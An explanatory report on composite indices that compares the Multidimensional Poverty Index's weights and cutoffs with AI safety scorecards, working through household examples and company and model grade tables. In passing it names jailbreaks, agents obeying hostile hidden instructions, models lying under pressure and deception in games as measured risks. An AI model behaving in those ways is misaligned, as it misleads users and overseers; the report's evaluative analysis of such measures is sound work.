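# Multidimensional poverty indices as a model for AI risk scorecards, and how weights and cutoffs decide which systems count as high risk

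## What poverty indices and AI safety scorecards have in common

A composite index combines several separate measurements into one number or grade. Economists build such indices for things that no single instrument can measure, such as poverty or human development. More recently, researchers and nonprofit organisations have begun to build them for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Makers of both kinds of index must decide which measurements to include, how much each should count, and how bad the total has to be before a person counts as poor or an AI system as high risk.

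The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) adds up hardships that have no natural common unit, such as a shared toilet and a missed year of school. A child's missed schooling has a weight of one-sixth, while cooking with charcoal, having no electricity and sharing a toilet with neighbours each have a weight of one-eighteenth. A woman whose household has all four hardships scores one-third, the lowest score at which the index counts a person as poor. If the household gets electricity, her score falls to five-eighteenths and she no longer counts as poor, although the child is still out of school and the household still cooks with charcoal.

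Suppose a chatbot takes four tests. The first measures how often its refusals fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The others check for false statements of fact, leaks of personal data and poor answers in Swahili. One evaluator gives each test a weight of 0.25 and calls a system high risk when the weights of the tests it fails add up to at least 0.5. A chatbot that fails only the jailbreak test is not high risk under this rule, but one that fails on facts and Swahili is. A second evaluator, who thinks jailbreaks matter more than the other three problems combined, gives that test a weight of 0.55 and each of the others 0.15. With the same cutoff and the same test results, both verdicts are reversed.

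### The basic terms

The unit of assessment is whatever receives the result, such as a person, country, company or model. An indicator is a single measured item, such as years of schooling or the outcome of a jailbreak test, and a dimension is a group of related indicators, such as health or governance. The weight of an indicator or dimension is its share of the total, and the weights sum to 1.

The word "cutoff" has two meanings. A deprivation cutoff is a line within one indicator. In the MPI's schooling indicator the line is six years, so everyone in a household is deprived in that indicator if no member who is old enough has completed six years of school. For an AI system or a company, this report calls a deprivation a shortfall. The overall cutoff is the minimum deprivation score at which a unit counts as poor or high risk. That score is the sum of the weights of all the indicators in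 which the unit is deprived. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster formalized this procedure, which is known as the Alkire-Foster method.

Compensatory aggregation means combining scores so that a good result on one dimension can offset a bad result on another, as in an average of school marks. The MPI leaves much less room for this because achievement above a deprivation cutoff does not count. A university degree in the household earns no more credit than six years of primary school, so the extra education cannot offset a lack of clean water.

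### The global Multidimensional Poverty Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre at the University of Oxford, have published the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) every year since 2010. The index covers ten indicators in three equally weighted dimensions (health, education and standard of living). Alkire and Selden (2026) explain in *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries* that it complements the international poverty line of $3.00 a day, which measures only monetary poverty.

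The current edition of UNDP's index, the *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (October 2026), counts 1.2 billion poor people among the 6.3 billion who live in 108 countries, or 18.9 per cent. More than half of the poor are children. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest poverty rate of any region, at 51.4 per cent. UNDP's *2025 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI)* (2025) counted 1.1 billion poor people in 109 countries.

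This is the first increase in the index's history, though the two headline figures overstate it. The like-for-like rise is 51.5 million people, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). Only 13 of the 108 countries had new survey estimates. In the other 95, revised population figures alone added 15.8 million to the count. The rest of the rise reflects a mix of real changes in poverty, demographic shifts and differences in which indicators successive surveys covered. So even a mature index with fixed weights can change for reasons that have little to do with people's living conditions.

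Places with similar overall scores can also differ in what makes them poor. Alkire and Selden compare two districts of Lesotho, Butha-Buthe and Mohale's Hoek, whose MPI values are almost the same (0.120 and 0.124). Undernutrition accounts for far more of the poverty in Butha-Buthe, and lack of schooling for far more in Mohale's Hoek. A ministry that saw only the totals would have no reason to treat the two districts differently. The publishers therefore release the breakdown by indicator along with the total.

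### AI safety scorecards

An AI safety scorecard grades companies, models or applications on several aspects of safety and usually gives an overall result. A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six dimensions, which the institute calls domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in each domain, using weights of their own choosing, and the institute averaged their grades. No company scored above a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

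The MPI is based on household surveys, in which interviewers ask about the same items in every home. The company grades are instead based largely on public policies, research, press reporting and company disclosures, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Reviewers therefore have little evidence for grading a company that publishes little, whatever it does in private. The institute tries to fill some of the gaps by sending the companies a questionnaire.

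A scorecard can also let a high grade in one domain offset a low grade in another. In the Future of Life Institute's domain table, Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most severe AI failures. Both grades count toward its overall C+, so openness about its models makes up for part of what the reviewers found missing in its plans for catastrophe. A reader who sees only the overall grade cannot tell that this has happened.

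Journalists are among the main users of such scorecards. *The New York Times*, *Nature*, Reuters and many others covered the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard. The institute also addresses the companies themselves, giving each a list of recommendations for raising its future scores. Other scorecards are meant for buyers and officials. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which introduces an AI Pluralism Index for AI providers, says that policymakers, procurers and the public need comparable evidence.

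### Scores, rankings and high-risk labels

A composite index can produce a score, a ranking or a label, and the same data can support one of these much better than another.

A score places a unit on a scale. In the 2025 edition of the MPI, Chad had a value of 0.517 and Tuvalu 0.008. The difference reflects both how many people are poor and how many deprivations the poor suffer at once.

A ranking shows the order of the units but not how far apart they are. It also sets no standard for what is good enough, so Anthropic can rank first with a C+. A unit's rank also depends on everyone else's results. In the latest AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute does credit Meta with real improvement, but a company can gain a place just because a rival has got worse. Rankings of the same thing by different makers may also disagree widely.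 *Are We Ready for AI?*, a study of seven leading indexes of how prepared countries are for AI, found average correlations of only 33 to 47 per cent between the major rankings, where 100 per cent would mean full agreement. It attributes this to the makers' different ideas of what "readiness" is.

An overall cutoff sorts units into labelled classes. The MPI labels people "poor" if their deprivation score is one-third or more. A second cutoff at one-half identifies the severely poor, who make up 304 million of the 560 million poor people in the least developed countries. For AI, *CORTEX* (2025) proposes giving each type of vulnerability a weighted composite score and sorting the scores into five tiers. In its worked examples, failures in handing a problem from an AI system to a human score 0.543, and hostile use of AI against infrastructure scores 0.512. Both are labelled "Moderate", which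 hides the difference between them. The labels would also make two nearly equal scores look very different if they fell on either side of a tier boundary.

Different decisions need different outputs. A ranking is enough for a hospital choosing between two products if at least one of them is acceptable. A regulator deciding whether a legal duty applies needs a label, because knowing that a system is the third safest of nine does not help with that decision. The AI Safety Index provides scores and a ranking but no high-risk label, and the closest it comes to one is a grade of F.

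### Companies, models and uses

AI scorecards also differ in what they assess. Some grade a company's safety practices, others a model's measured behaviour, and others the risk of a particular use. Readers easily mistake one kind for another because the company, the model and the product often share a name.

The AI Safety Index rates companies. eWeek warns that its scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs, and recommends using it to judge a vendor's governance rather than to choose a product. A well-governed company can release a model with a serious flaw, and a model can do well in tests even if its developer has published no safety framework. Alibaba Cloud comes close to the second case, since the reviewers found no framework but better benchmark results than they had expected.

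*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores individual models to collect evidence for the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. It scores a model's responses to test items under several conditions, and the user can either average all the conditions or count only the worst response to each item. Counting only the worst response prevents a good answer from offsetting a bad answer to the same item. Good answers to other items can still offset it, because the dashboard averages the worst responses over a whole group of items.

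Neither kind of result is enough to determine whether a given use is safe. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, describe a hospital official choosing between two systems that detect diabetic eye disease from retina scans. One may raise more false alarms, which lead to needless treatment and wasted hours, while the other may miss more cases, leaving those patients with later and less promising care. The error rates are properties of the models, but how much each error matters depends on the patients and the clinic. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) accounts for this in its tables for judging an AI application, which list categories of harms and benefits and let users set the weights to suit their sector.

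Most existing measures of AI systems don't cover how the systems are used. Another paper with the main title *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of evaluations in AI ethics, found that most of them test an isolated component, typically the model or its outputs, and often without reference to a specific harm. One measure in the review, for example, counts offensive language in a model's output but doesn't record who reads it or how it affects them. Few of the measures with a pass mark came with much discussion of where to set it. This is unsurprising, according to the review, because a suitable threshold varies with the application, the users and the tolerance for risk.

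The MPI has an easier task than an AI scorecard because it assesses the same people who suffer the deprivations it records. An AI scorecard usually grades a company or its model for harm that would fall on somebody else, and a third party, the buyer, decides what the system does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists among the unsettled issues of AI governance whether to hold a system's developers or its buyers accountable.

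### Earlier work joining the two fields

No published work appears to apply the Alkire-Foster method itself to AI systems, so the comparison between poverty indices and AI scorecards is analytical and does not describe an established practice.

The MPI and some work in AI ethics both draw on the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen originated and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further. The approach judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be, instead of by their income or reported happiness. In the standard example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) repeats this example and builds an ethical framework for AI on the approach. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which uses the same approach to model the benefits and moral failures of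 AI systems, describes the approach's influence in AI ethics as limited, with some notable exceptions.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, borrow from a different part of economics, the measurement of inequality. They extend the Gini index, best known as a measure of how unequally a country's income is spread, to several dimensions and apply it to a repository of AI incidents from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They find that harms to the environment, infrastructure, property, physical safety and democracy are the most concentrated in severity and frequency. This helps to decide which kinds of harm deserve attention first, but it doesn't separate high-risk systems from others.

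The AI scorecard most similar to a poverty index is the "Human Impact Scorecard" of Jenkins and Nericcio. They start from a list of capabilities such as bodily health, affiliation and play, choose those that matter in the field where a system will operate, and attach measurements to each, many of them from development economics. This resembles the choice of dimensions and indicators for the MPI, but the two differ on cutoffs. The MPI consists of ten minimum benchmarks and a rule for adding up the failures. Jenkins and Nericcio advise against minimum benchmarks because they fear that organisations will treat an assessment as a list of boxes to tick.

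## How the Alkire-Foster method decides who is poor

A poverty measure has to identify who is poor and then combine the data on them into a figure for the whole population. Economists have treated these steps, called identification and aggregation, separately since a 1976 paper by Amartya Sen. If poverty means low income, identification requires only one cutoff. With ten indicators it is harder, because a household may be well above the cutoff for schooling and well below the one for water.

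In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, Alkire and Foster (2009) identified the poor using the two kinds of cutoff introduced earlier, the deprivation cutoffs and the overall cutoff, written k. A 1985 British study, *Poor Britain*, had already counted hardships, calling people poor if they had at least three deprivations from a list of 26. Alkire and Foster turned this practice into a general rule and added a family of measures with known mathematical properties.

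The method's arithmetic is not specific to poverty, and *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, presents it as a general framework that suits other phenomena too. OPHI, the Oxford centre that publishes the MPI with UNDP, takes the same view, and its *Technical introduction to the AF Method* lists schools, clinics and firms among the possible units of assessment.

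### Indicators, deprivation cutoffs and weights

The method starts from a table of achievements, with a row for each unit, such as a household, and a column for each indicator. One cell might hold "eight years of school" and the next "water from a river". Every entry in a row has to describe the same unit, so the indicators for households usually all come from one survey.

Alkire (2011), in *Multidimensional Poverty and its Discontents*, gives the example of a man whose house has good sanitation but whose wife died in childbirth and whose young child is malnourished. National rates of sanitation, maternal death and child malnutrition cannot show whether he is poor, because they do not record which hardships fall on the same people. Suppose there are four people and four possible hardships, and each hardship affects one person. The rate for each hardship is 25 per cent whether one person has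 all four or each person has one. With equal weights and an overall cutoff of one-half, the method counts one person as poor in the first case and nobody in the second.

The next step replaces each achievement with a 1 or a 0. If xᵢⱼ is the achievement of unit i in indicator j, and zⱼ is the deprivation cutoff for that indicator, then the new entry gᵢⱼ is 1 when xᵢⱼ is below zⱼ and 0 otherwise. Each indicator also has a weight wⱼ. The table below gives the choices behind the global MPI. The definitions come from UNDP and, for housing and assets, from *Revising the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues, 2020).

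| Dimension | Indicator | Everyone in the household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | any child, or any adult under 70, with nutritional data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | Child mortality | a child under 18 died in the five years before the survey | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | no member who is old enough has completed six years of school | 1/6 |
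| Education | School attendance | a child of school age, up to the age for finishing class eight, is not attending | 1/6 |
| Living standards | Cooking fuel | the household cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Sanitation | the toilet is below the international standard, or other households share it | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Drinking water | there is no safe source, or the round trip on foot takes 30 minutes or more | 1/18 |
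| Living standards | Electricity | there is none | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Housing | the walls or roof are of rudimentary materials, or the floor is a natural one such as earth | 1/18 |
| Living standards | Assets | the household has no car or truck and at most one item from a list that includes a radio, a telephone, a bicycle and a refrigerator | 1/18 |

Each dimension gets one-third of the total weight, split equally among its indicators. Living standards has six indicators, so each counts for a third as much as an indicator of health or education. Whether these weights are justified is disputed.

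The publishers also choose the deprivation cutoffs, and they have changed them. Until 2018, five years of schooling were enough to avoid being counted as deprived in education, a child's death counted however long ago it had happened, and the housing indicator covered only the floor. Alkire and colleagues point out that such a revision changes who is poor even though the weights and the overall cutoff stay the same. Rules for missing information also affect scores, and in the original index an unasked question could lower a household's score but never raise it. A household counted as not deprived in school attendance if it had no school-age children, and as not deprived in child mortality if the interviewers had asked nobody about it.

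### Scoring four households

Alkire and colleagues work through an example with four households and 20 people. The version here uses housing instead of the older flooring indicator, which doesn't change the result.

| Indicator | Weight | A (4 people) | B (7 people) | C (5 people) | D (4 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Child mortality | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
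| Years of schooling | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| School attendance | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking fuel | 1/18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sanitation | 1/18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drinking water | 1/18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Electricity | 1/18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Housing | 1/18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assets | 1/18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Deprivation score** | | **0.22** | **0.72** | **0.39** | **0.50** |
| **Poor if k = 1/3** | | **no** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |

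As a formula, the deprivation score of unit i is

cᵢ = w₁gᵢ₁ + w₂gᵢ₂ + … + w_d gᵢ_d

where d is the number of indicators. Household D has lost a child and lacks schooling, electricity, clean fuel and assets, so its score is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/18 + 1/18 + 1/18, or one-half. A unit is poor if cᵢ ≥ k. The MPI has kept k at one-third since 2010, and UNDP's *Avances y retrocesos* gives the same line for the 2026 edition. A household that just reaches a deprivation cutoff escapes deprivation, whereas one that just reaches the overall cutoff is poor.

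With these weights there are three ways for a household to arrive at exactly one-third:

- two deprivations in health or education
- one deprivation in health or education and three in living standards
- all six deprivations in living standards

This makes 87 different minimal combinations of indicators. The index gives them all the same label, so a household with an undernourished child and another child out of school is labeled the same as a healthy, educated household that lacks all six material things.

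Every weight is a multiple of 1/18, so scores move in steps of 1/18. No household can score between 5/18 (0.278) and 6/18 (0.333), so any k above 0.278 and up to one-third, such as 0.30, identifies the same people as poor. Published MPI results also include people "vulnerable" to poverty, who score between one-fifth and one-third. Household A is in this range, while B and D reach the severe poverty cutoff of one-half.

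### Why the overall cutoff lies between one deprivation and all of them

The simplest rules for combining deprivations need no weights. Under the union rule, a person is poor if deprived in any one indicator, which is the same as setting k no higher than the smallest weight. Under the intersection rule, a person is poor only if deprived in every indicator, so k = 1. Changing the weight on schooling from 0.01 to 0.9 doesn't change who is poor under either rule, which is an advantage because it is hard to agree on weights. Nearly all the multidimensional measures economists defined before Alkire and Foster used the union rule.

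In the example, the union rule counts all 20 people as poor, because all four households cook with solid fuel, and the intersection rule counts nobody. Alkire reports that on the 2010 MPI, the union rule would have classed an average of 58 per cent of people across 104 countries as poor, and the intersection rule 0 per cent. With k at one-third, the index counted 1.7 billion people as poor, or 32 per cent of the combined population of those countries.

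The union rule is open to objection because a single deprivation is weak evidence of poverty. The high count alone is not an objection, since more than half of these populations might really be poor. Alkire gives several innocent explanations for a deprivation: a family may cook with wood in a separate, well-ventilated kitchen, a self-made millionaire may never have gone to school, and a low body weight may come from fasting or fashion. The survey may also be wrong, and one wrong entry is enough for the union rule to count a person as poor. With more indicators, the rule will catch more such cases.

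The intersection rule has the opposite fault. Alkire and Foster give the example of a healthy person who is deprived in everything else, whom the rule would count as not poor. Both rules also depend heavily on the number of indicators. Adding an eleventh could only increase the number of people counted as poor under the union rule, and could only reduce it under the intersection rule.

These arguments concern particular indicators and data, so they do not rule out the union rule everywhere. Alkire and Foster accept that k could be set at the union level if every deprivation on the list were a terrible human rights abuse and the data were highly reliable. An AI evaluator with a short list of intolerable failures could defend the union rule in the same way.

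An intermediate cutoff can also make one indicator decisive on its own, if that indicator's weight is at least k. The second evaluator of the chatbot described earlier did this by giving the jailbreak test a weight of 0.55 against a cutoff of 0.5. Alkire and Foster describe a similar design, in which one indicator has half the total weight and the others share the rest equally. With k at one-half, a person is poor if deprived in the main indicator *or* in all the others. If k is raised very slightly, the person must be deprived in the main indicator *and* in at least one other.

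No formula determines k, but Alkire and Foster offer several grounds for choosing it. The choice may express a judgement about how many deprivations a society should tolerate in one person's life. Evidence about what people value may also help. If people who have six of the seven good things on a list tend not to care about the seventh, perhaps a person should lack at least two before counting as poor. A government may also pick the k that identifies the poorest tenth of the population, or as many people as its budget can cover. Using the budget is convenient for rationing help, but it makes whether someone counts as poor depend on the government's finances as well as on the person's circumstances.

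### From households to a national figure

After identification, the method sets all the deprivations of people who are not poor to zero, a step called censoring. Household A's row becomes all zeros and its score falls from 0.22 to 0, while the rows of B, C and D do not change. The justification is the one already given against the union rule, that isolated deprivations may not indicate poverty. Alkire warns that censoring is easy to overlook, though it affects every later figure, sometimes considerably.

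In household A, censoring removes the death of a child from the count. Fifteen of the 20 people, or 75 per cent, live in a household that has recently lost a child, but only 11 of those 15 are poor, so the index uses a rate of 55 per cent. A health ministry planning a service for all bereaved or at-risk families would need the uncensored rates, which are still available.

Three numbers then describe the population. The headcount ratio H is the share of people who are poor. If q is the number of poor people and n the total number of people,

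H = q / n = 16 / 20 = 0.80

The intensity A is the average deprivation score among the poor. Each person counts once, so larger households count for more:

A = (7 × 0.722 + 5 × 0.389 + 4 × 0.500) / 16 = 0.563

The adjusted headcount ratio is their product:

M0 = H × A = 0.80 × 0.563 = 0.45

Adding the censored scores of all 20 people and dividing by 20 gives the same figure. If everyone were deprived in every indicator, M0 would be 1, and the deprivations of the poor in the example amount to 45 per cent of that maximum. The "MPI value" that UNDP publishes for a country is its M0.

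Two populations with the same M0 can be poor in different ways. In another example from Alkire and colleagues, half the people in one society are poor and have an average score of 0.75. In the other, three-quarters are poor and have an average score of 0.5. M0 is 0.375 in both. Publishing H and A next to M0 reveals the difference, but A is an average, so a value of 0.5 may mean that every poor person scores 0.5, or that half score one-third and the other half two-thirds.

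### How the measure responds to change

The method works with ordered categories, which matters for its use outside poverty research. Toilets have a natural order, from none through a pit and a shared toilet to a private one, but no natural numerical values. Suppose one village has a household with no toilet and a household with a private one, and a second village has two households with pits. If the four categories are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, the first village has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. If they are worth 0, 6, 8 and 10 points, the second village has the higher average, 6 against 5. Both scales respect the order, so neither is more correct, yet they rank the villages differently. M0 avoids this problem because it depends only on which side of the cutoff a household is on. If the cutoff requires at least a pit, the first village has one deprived household and the second has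 none, whatever the points. An AI scorecard that turned "low", "medium" and "high" risk into 1, 2 and 3 and took the average would have the same problem.

M0 also stays the same when a person who is not poor becomes better off. If household A switches to clean fuel, M0 and its components H and A do not change. Alkire and Foster call this property poverty focus, and it prevents gains among people who are not poor from hiding poverty elsewhere. The drawback is that losses among these people also leave M0 unchanged until they push someone over the cutoff.

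M0 falls whenever a poor person loses a deprivation, but H may not. If household B gets electricity, its score drops from 13/18 to 12/18. All seven members are still poor, so H remains 0.80, but A falls to 0.538 and M0 to 0.431. A ministry judged on H alone would get no credit for the connection. Alkire and Foster consider this a serious defect of H, and they combine H with A mainly for this reason.

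However, removing deprivations of equal weight can reduce M0 by different amounts. Household C begins with a score of 7/18. Electricity would lower its score to 6/18, which still counts as poor, and M0 would fall by 0.014. If the household then got safe water as well, its score would fall to 5/18, below the cutoff, and M0 would fall by a further 0.083. Water has the same weight as electricity but six times the effect, because censoring also removes C's undernutrition, bad sanitation and solid fuel from the total. A would rise from 0.55 to 0.64 even though nobody is worse off, because C, the least deprived of the poor households, is no longer included in the average. A rise in A therefore cannot safely be read as bad news without looking at H.

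Finally, M0 can be broken down by group and by indicator. The national value is the average of the group values, weighted by population. In the example, households A and B are urban and C and D are rural. Everyone in the rural households is poor, compared with 64 per cent of people in the urban ones, but urban M0 is slightly higher (0.46 against 0.44) because B has so many deprivations at once. Weighted by the 11 urban and nine rural people, the two values average 0.45.

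For indicators, the formula is

M0 = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

where hⱼ is the share of the population that is both poor and deprived in indicator j. In the example that share is 80 per cent for electricity and 55 per cent for years of schooling. Schooling nevertheless contributes about 20 per cent of M0 and electricity only 10 per cent, since schooling has three times the weight. The split is not quite a clean one, as Alkire and Foster acknowledge. Whether a missing electricity connection enters the total at all depends on what else the household lacks.

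Alkire and Foster split poverty by population group and by indicator, using a 2004 survey of 45,884 adults in the United States. They gave equal weight to four indicators (income, self-reported health, health insurance and schooling) and counted a person with at least two deprivations as poor. Hispanic people made up 19.8 per cent of the sample and 37.5 per cent of those below the income line, but 46.6 per cent of the multidimensionally poor. African Americans made up 20.0 per cent of the income-poor but 16.0 per cent of the multidimensionally poor. The split by indicator explains the higher Hispanic share. Lack of schooling and insurance accounted for nearly two-thirds of all deprivations among multidimensionally poor Hispanic adults, and low income for little more than a fifth. The headcount ratio, H, would also have shown the change in who was poor, but it cannot be broken down by indicator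 to show the reason.

### What 0/1 coding leaves out

The most obvious objection to the method is that a 1 doesn't show how far a unit falls short of the cutoff. A household whose best-educated member left school after five years gets the same entry as one in which nobody ever went. If the cutoff for a jailbreak test were a 5 per cent failure rate, a chatbot that failed 6 per cent of the time and one that failed 60 per cent of the time would both get a 1. M0 therefore does not rise when a poor person's existing deprivation gets worse, or fall when it eases without reaching the cutoff.

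Alkire and Foster concede the point and reply with two further measures, M1 and M2. Both replace each 1 in the censored table with the size of the gap, as a proportion of the cutoff:

gap = (zⱼ − xᵢⱼ) / zⱼ

With a cutoff of six years, someone with five years of schooling has a gap of 1/6, and someone with none has a gap of 1. M1 is H × A × G, where G is the average gap over all the deprivations of the poor. M2 is H × A × S, where S is the average of the squared gaps, which gives more importance to the worst cases. In M1, a first year of school for someone who has had none reduces the gap by as much as a sixth year for someone who has had five. In M2, the first year counts 11 times as much, because it lowers the squared gap from 1 to 25/36, while the sixth year lowers it from 1/36 to 0.

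M1 and M2 require every indicator to be on a ratio scale, that is, one with a true zero on which "half as much" means something. Years of schooling and income qualify, but types of toilet do not. If an analyst assigns numbers to toilet types, the gaps depend on the numbers chosen, and a different choice may reverse the ranking of two countries, as it did for the two villages. A yes-or-no indicator, such as whether a home has electricity, has no depth to record. The global MPI contains several such indicators and uses M0.

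Many AI test results are failure rates, which have a true zero, so the data problem may be less severe for them than for household surveys. The reply has a more serious weakness for a label such as "high risk", because M1 and M2 identify the poor exactly as M0 does, from the table of 1s and 0s. Depth affects how much poverty they measure but not who is poor. A household where nobody has ever attended school, but which lacks nothing else, scores 1/6 and is not poor under any of the three measures.

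OPHI mentions a remedy that does affect the label, a second, stricter set of deprivation cutoffs that separates the extremely deprived from the deprived. This works with ordered categories and needs no ratio scale, but it requires justifying two cutoffs for every indicator instead of one.

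## How AI scorecards produce a grade or a risk level

AI scorecards differ most in how they combine their measurements. Some average them, some count yes-or-no items, some compare a total or a rate with set boundaries, and some apply a label as soon as a system meets a single condition. The Alkire-Foster method compares a weighted count with a fixed cutoff.

### The AI Safety Index: an average of expert grades

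Five of the nine companies in the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index answered its 35-question survey. The institute's staff sort the answers and the public evidence into grading sheets for the six domains. The indicators on the sheets take very different forms. Under "current harms", for example, reviewers see scores on four sets of safety tests, a description of each company's privacy settings, and an account of lawsuits against it.

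No formula puts these on a common scale. Each reviewer reads the sheets for a domain and picks one letter for each company, using a short description of what the letters mean. In risk assessment, a B means robust assessments, limited external review and good control of serious harms, while a D means fragmented assessments, no external review and poor control. A company with robust internal tests and no external review fits part of each description, so the reviewer must decide which part matters more.

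The reviewers therefore set their own weights inside a domain, and outsiders cannot work them out because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, but their effect is sometimes visible. On the safety tests, the models of xAI and Google DeepMind had equal averages in three of the four sets, and xAI's model did better in the fourth. The reviewers still gave Google DeepMind a C for current harms and xAI an F. The test scores cannot explain this gap, so it has to come from the other five indicators. The reviewers pointed to reports that people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of people, including minors.

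Letting reviewers use their discretion makes grades less consistent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all dropped earlier bans on military use of their models, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. A fixed weight on military use would have applied to all four companies.

The institute converts the letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F. Most steps on this scale are 0.3 or 0.4 points, but the step between F and D- is 0.7. A company therefore gains more by improving from F to D- than by improving two steps from D- to D+. Letter grades are ordered categories, like the types of toilet in the two villages, and spacing the numbers differently would produce different averages.

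A company's score for a domain is the mean of the reviewers' grades, although not every reviewer grades every domain. The overall score is the mean of the six domain scores, so each domain has a weight of one-sixth. If a reviewer weighted a domain's indicators equally, each of the four in existential safety would have a weight of 1/24 in the overall score, and each of the ten in information sharing would have a weight of 1/60.

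| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F |
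| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall score and grade** | **2.66 (C+)** | **2.28 (C)** | **2.01 (C)** | **1.32 (D+)** | **0.88 (D-)** | **0.87 (D-)** | **0.65 (F)** | **0.47 (F)** | **0.33 (F)** |

The last step converts the overall score back into a letter. The published grades are all consistent with giving each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches. In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31 points and a C+. In summer 2026, OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C, because a C+ begins at 2.3. Axios also reports a C, although one passage in the index lists a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell further over the same period, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, and xAI missed a passing grade by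 0.05.

The domain letters hide differences in the same way. Three companies have a C+ in risk assessment, but the institute ranks OpenAI first in that domain. Readers also cannot calculate the exact overall scores from the letters. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55 points, while its published score is 2.66.

### The Risk Index: an average of test scores

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, uses no panel for its Risk Index. It runs six tests on each model and takes the plain average, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains. The tests are:

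- **Agent Red Teaming**, which measures how vulnerable AI agents are to malicious users and to hostile instructions hidden in the material they read
- **the refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test**, which measures how far a model helps with hazardous questions about viruses
- **Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration**, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on 2,500 expert-level questions
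- **MASK**, which measures how easily pressure makes a model lie
- **Machiavelli**, which measures deception in text-based games
- **TextQuests Harm**, which measures needlessly harmful acts in adventure games

The grading sheets of the Future of Life Institute reproduce the scores as they stood on 15 May 2026.

| Model | Agent attacks | Virology | Miscalibration | Lying | Deception | Harmful acts | Average |
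|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | **34.8** |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | **42.3** |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | **47.1** |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | **54.5** |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba Cloud) | missing | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | **56.3** |
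| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | **57.7** |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | **60.2** |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | **69.3** |

This kind of average is fully compensatory, meaning that good results on some measures can offset bad results on others. Grok 4.3 is almost as vulnerable to agent attacks as the worst models in the table, but it has the third-best total because it does well on virology and causes little harm in adventure games. Ten points of overconfidence in an exam also worsen a model's total as much as ten points of help with dangerous viruses.

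Even when tests have equal weights, those with more widely spread scores have more influence on the ranking. The eight models' scores differ by at most 14 points on deception but by up to 58 on virology. GPT-5.5 beats Claude Opus 4.7 on three of the six tests but finishes 7.5 points behind overall, and virology accounts for about seven of those points.

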